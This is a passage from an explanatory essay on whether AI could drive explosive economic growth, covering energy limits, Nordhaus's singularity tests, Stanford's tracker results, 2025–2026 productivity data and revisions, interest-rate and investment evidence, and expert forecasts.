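Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, partly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a system that only has to last one year. Its panels are thin plastic films that robots would roll out over the ground like farm sheeting. The system, including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Adding the energy and time needed to build the factories gives a shortest doubling time of about 16 days.

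The materials would last for several doublings. At 100 TW the panels would need more caesium and iodine than current reserves hold, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. Tin would run short at around 1,000 TW. Copper would run short only once panels covered most of the land.

This design exists only on paper. Binder developed it with the help of an AI model, and it relies on parts that nobody has yet made at scale or shown to last a full year. It also covers only energy, while robots and computer chips need much longer supply chains, and Binder accepts that these might slow growth more. The calculation shows that energy alone does not rule out Hanson's forecast, but it does not show that a whole economy could grow that fast.

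### Where a hyperbola would bend

Roodman's noise-free path is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047. The real economy has already fallen well below this path, but if it had kept to it, output in 2044 would be about 74 times its 2019 level and doubling once a year. Binder thinks this is about as fast as an automated economy could grow with present methods, so without better technology the growth rate would stop rising there. Growth would then be exponential, and output would no longer reach infinity at a finite date.

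But output would keep growing. If it kept doubling every year and energy use rose with it, the economy would need as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the sun by about 2051. Waste heat or a shortage of land would probably slow growth well before then. Physical limits therefore rule out infinite output but leave room for many doublings. The nearest limit in the energy table is six doublings away, and the world economy doubled between six and seven times from 1820 to 2019.

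## What current economic statistics show

If AI were about to cause explosive growth, some signs should appear in economic statistics before growth reached 30% a year. Economists have identified possible signs, and a research group at Stanford now tracks them. So far, output and productivity are growing at ordinary rates. Some other expected changes are happening, but most of them began long before generative AI.

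### Nordhaus's tests

The best-known tests appear in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, by the Nobel-winning economist Nordhaus (2021). He defined a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth rise rapidly, so he tested for a strong acceleration rather than infinite output. The table lists his six tests and the reasoning behind each.

| What Nordhaus tested | What should happen near a singularity | Why |
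|---|---|---|
| How easily capital replaces labour | The elasticity of substitution is above 1 | Otherwise the work that machines can't do limits output |
| Productivity growth | It rises | Machines speed up both research and production |
| Capital's share of income | It rises towards 100% | Income goes to the owners of machines instead of to workers |
| Capital relative to output | It rises, and keeps rising faster | Cheap machines accumulate faster than output grows |
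| Information capital's share of all capital | It rises | Computers and software do more of the work |
| Productivity growth missing from official statistics | It rises | Many digital improvements are free or hard to value |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, as he had in a 2015 draft of the paper. In the draft, he wrote that the key question was how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs (Nordhaus 2015). If the two are complements, the rest of the economy limits growth, however cheap information gets.

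### The Stanford tracker

AI has improved greatly since 2021, so Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford updated Nordhaus's tests in *Tracking the economic singularity* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). They kept three of his indicators: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital.

The tracker drops substitutability because timely, consistent estimates are hard to produce. It also drops unmeasured productivity because official statistics exclude it by definition, though a measure of it is planned. The ratio of capital to output is left out because it could rise or fall. In the fully automated economy described earlier, where output is A · K, this ratio is 1/A. If each machine became twice as productive, the ratio would halve, although growth would be faster. These are sensible reasons, but they leave the tracker without a direct measure of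 what Nordhaus considered the key question.

The Stanford researchers added measures of output, interest rates and energy. They also calculated how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital, counting every stage of the supply chain. If that share reached 100% in electronics, machines would make electronics without any paid human work, from the mine to the finished product.

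To judge whether an indicator has changed, the researchers fit a straight-line trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and allow for departures that last several periods. They then simulate thousands of possible values for the years after 2019, assuming the trend stopped in 2010. An indicator counts as mild evidence of transformation if its average over the past year is higher than 80% of the simulated values, as strong evidence if it is higher than 95%, and as contradictory evidence if it is in the bottom 20%.

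These were the results on 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Capital's share of spending on electronics, through the supply chain | Neutral |
| The same share in the industry where it is highest | Neutral |
| Growth in total energy use | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |
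| Real interest rates | Mild |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |

The researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". If none of the 12 indicators had a trend and nothing had changed, about 2.4 would still count as mild or strong evidence by chance. Six do, but several of them measure closely related things, such as the spread of software.

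Both strong results also depend heavily on the method. The simulations assume that trends stopped in 2010, so an indicator that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually count as strong evidence. The researchers chose this assumption because a transformation could begin as a long, steady trend. But they describe both indicators as continuing their historical upward trends, so neither shows that anything changed when generative AI arrived.

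Capital's share of income has risen further since July. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that workers' share of output, which falls as capital's rises, dropped to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. AI might be contributing, but so might large firms with more power to set prices, weaker unions and the movement of factory work abroad. Output also jumped that quarter, and pay tends to lag behind such jumps, so part of the fall could reverse when wages catch up.

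### Growth in 2025 and 2026

The US economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annualised rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Growth was much slower in the previous three quarters, at 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second. Over all four quarters, the economy grew by about 2.3%. Forecasts based on early data for the fourth quarter of 2026 point to growth of 2.9% (Chinn, 2026, *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*).

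Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, also jumped in the third quarter. It rose at an annualised rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but was only 2.4% higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year. That is well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the past year, and manufacturing output has grown by just 0.1% a year since late 2019. If factories had begun to build more factories, as in Binder's calculations, output would be growing much faster.

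Britain's figures are similar to America's overall. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, because output rose by 2% while hours fell by 0.5%. Since 2019, British productivity has grown by only about 1.2% a year. Britain's statistics office had just changed how it estimates hours worked, and the new method produces higher estimates of productivity growth than the old one.

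Growth in both countries is far below 30%. It is also far below the roughly 7% that the world economy would need to follow Roodman's fitted path, although rich countries usually grow more slowly than the world as a whole.

### How far the figures move

Statisticians revise these figures as more information arrives. The table shows some recent revisions to US data. The earlier figures for the start of 2026 come from Quartz (2026) and Miami Herald (2026), and those for the second quarter follow from the revision given in BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

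| Statistic | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, first quarter of 2026 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth, second quarter of 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| GDP growth, third quarter of 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Productivity growth, first quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Productivity growth, third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Jobs added in 2025 | 584,000 | 181,000 |

Changes of nearly one percentage point in quarterly growth are routine, so one or two quarters of data would not be enough to be sure that AI had added half a point.

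### Did AI raise US productivity in 2025?

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that AI's effect on productivity had finally become visible (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). BLS had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 by more than two thirds, while forecasters thought the economy had grown at a rate of 3.7% in the last quarter of that year. Such fast growth with so few new jobs implies that output per worker rose. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the previous decade's average of 1.4%.

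Later data weakened this case. The economy turned out to have grown at a rate of 0.2% in that quarter, not 3.7%. The first official estimate of productivity growth for 2025 was 2.2%, down from 3.0% in 2024 but above the 2.0% of 2023, according to CME Group (2026). By late March the figure for 2025 was 2.1%, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026).

The lower job count raised estimated productivity in 2024 as well as 2025. In March, BLS (2026) reduced its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, without changing output. This raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Capital Economics' *US Productivity (Q4 2025)* (2026) called the 2025 average "hardly spectacular" but noted that growth strengthened in the second half of the year. Productivity rose by 2.5% from the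 last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, which is closer to Brynjolfsson's estimate. BEA has since reopened its GDP data from 2021 onward for revision (*Information on 2026 Annual Updates*), so the March productivity estimates are not final either.

Even a confirmed rise in productivity growth would not show that AI caused it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the US Federal Reserve, concludes that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries account for most of the gains since late 2022. Productivity has tended to grow faster in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the national rise.

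The best evidence for an effect from AI comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. The sector has averaged 7.7% since 2010, so its growth was about six percentage points faster than usual.

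The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so the sector makes up very roughly 7% of the economy. Six extra points of growth there would add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth. That would be a substantial contribution if AI caused all of it, but technology companies have also been cutting staff they hired during the pandemic, which can raise output per worker even without AI.

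Company surveys suggest why the national effect might still be small. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The executives believed AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. Similarly, The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that some estimates assume workers use all the time they save productively.

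Brynjolfsson explains the delay with a "J-curve", in which firms first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, which hides its benefits, and productivity takes off only later. Something like this may have happened with computers, which the economist Robert Solow joked in the 1980s were missing from the productivity statistics. At first, though, a J-curve looks the same as a technology with little effect. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in February that there may or may not be a J-curve.

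### How a boom can hide in the totals

A new industry's contribution to growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own growth rate. If AI made up 1% of output and doubled every year, it would add only about one percentage point to growth in the first year. The table shows such an industry in an economy that otherwise grows by 2% a year.

| Year | AI's share of output at the start | Growth of total output |
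|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% |
| 3 | 4% | 6% |
| 4 | 7% | 9% |
| 5 | 13% | 15% |
| 6 | 23% | 24% |
| 7 | 36% | 38% |

Growth in total output becomes explosive only in the seventh year, although nothing about the industry has changed since the first. At the start, total output grows by 3%, as it might in an ordinary good year. If the industry had begun at 0.1% of output, its effect would not have been noticeable in the national figures for several more years.

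Normal growth today is therefore weak evidence against explosive growth within a decade, just as fast growth in a small industry is weak evidence for it. The table assumes that people keep spending more on AI as it expands. If the price of AI services halved every year while the quantity doubled, the industry would stay at about 1% of spending and add around one point to growth each year, without any acceleration. Weak links would have roughly this effect, and in the first year the result would look almost identical to the case in the table.

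Spending on data centres is now at about this stage. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) found that investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle equalled 1.2% of US GDP in 2025, and company forecasts implied that it would double in 2026. Not all of this adds to US output, since the companies also build abroad and import much of their equipment. In the year to the last quarter of 2025, AI investment accounted for about a fifth of US growth, or 0.4 percentage points. This contribution comes from building the data centres, so it doesn't depend on whether they are later used.

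### What interest rates imply

Financial markets might reveal expectations of growth before growth itself arrives. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer them high interest rates. Trevor Chow and co-authors formalised this argument in 2025, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites it as one reason to track real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. Standard theory expresses the link as

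r = ρ + γ · g

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, while expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

In May 2026 the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 2.7%, so investors did not confidently expect explosive growth within that time. The Stanford researchers count interest rates as mild evidence of transformation because ten-year rates are high by recent standards but within their historical range.

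Low rates are much weaker evidence against a moderate chance of explosive growth. If growth exploded, people would become so rich that a bond's fixed payment would be worth almost nothing to them. Nearly all of the bond's value today therefore comes from the futures in which growth stays normal. If the chance of an explosion before the bond matures is p, its price falls by at most that fraction, and over T years this raises the annual interest rate by at most

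−ln(1 − p)/T

| Chance of explosive growth before the bond matures | Most it adds to a 10-year rate (points) | Most it adds to a 30-year rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

A one-in-five chance of explosive growth within 30 years would thus add less than a percentage point to the 30-year rate. Government borrowing, central-bank policy or the demand for money to build data centres could easily move rates by as much. In December 2026, for example, investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its main rate (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*). High rates would not be clear evidence of coming prosperity either, since people who feared a catastrophe would also have less reason to save.

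In the model by Wachter and Wachter, AI raises expected long-run growth to about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Because that growth is uncertain, people still want safe assets, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three percentage points instead.

### What AI companies' investment implies

Wachter and Wachter also tried to infer expected growth from companies' investment. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, with $755 billion forecast for 2026 and an estimated $1.09 trillion for 2027. Wachter and Wachter assumed that managers wouldn't spend this much unless they believed AI had become productive enough to justify the cost, and calculated how productive that is.

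It assumes that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year. If investment in 2022 just replaced what wore out, the companies owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of equipment. In the model, the best amount of equipment to own is proportional to AI's productivity, so if productivity rises by a factor of 2.7, the companies want about $1,667 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they would have to spend

155 + 1,047 + 1,250 = $2,452 billion

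The $155 billion replaces old equipment in the first year, the $1,047 billion pays for expansion, and the $1,250 billion replaces equipment that wears out in the next three years. The two researchers arrived at 2.7 by matching the total to the companies' actual and projected spending.

On its own, this jump adds about five percentage points to US output by 2030. The paper then assumes a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and the same again in 2030. It uses 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, not as an estimate. If both jumps happen, a case the paper calls "singularity", output gains 58 percentage points by 2030, although the paper's introduction gives about 40. Even the larger figure means growth of only about 12% a year over four years.

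The researchers instead base their long-run growth rate of 7% on the US stock market. Dividends were about 1% of share prices, and the researchers assume that investors require a return of about 8%, so dividends would have to grow by about 7% a year. If investors would accept 6%, dividends would have to grow by only about 5%. Companies also return money to shareholders by buying back shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total profits, so the economy could grow more slowly than dividends per share and still justify the share prices.

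The investment figures show that well-informed people are investing enormous sums in AI, but not that they are right to do so. Wachter and Wachter point out that companies overbuilt fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s, and that firms competing for the same customers can together invest more than the market will support. When they repeat the calculation for each company, the implied jump in productivity ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. This range suggests that investment also reflects each company's strategy and hopes of winning customers from the others. Three quarters of the $2,452 billion was still a forecast when the paper appeared. On the other hand, managers might be too cautious, in which case the true jump would be larger.

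### What experts forecast

Published forecasts vary widely, partly because they assume different kinds of AI. The US Congressional Budget Office expects generative AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, making output 1% higher by 2036, according to the bank BMO (2026). Anthropic researchers estimated in November 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth, but lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points in early 2026. BMO notes that Anthropic has an interest in high estimates. Even an extra 1.2 points would raise US productivity growth only from about 2% to a little over 3%.

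Much higher forecasts come from people who expect AI to become far more capable. Wachter and Wachter cite Elon Musk's prediction in May 2026 that the economy would double in five or six years, or grow 12% to 15% a year. They also report that over four years, users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their median date for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work, from about 2060 to about 2028. Someone could accept that forecast of AI's capabilities and still expect modest growth for decades because of weak links, as in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario.

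In July 2026 sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in warning that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Their statement was announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Brynjolfsson helped organise it, less than two weeks after his own lab's tracker had shown no decisive evidence of such a change. The two are compatible because the statement is about what may happen, while the tracker measures what has already happened. The signatories were volunteers, not a sample of the profession, so the statement cannot show how many economists agree or how likely they think such a change is.
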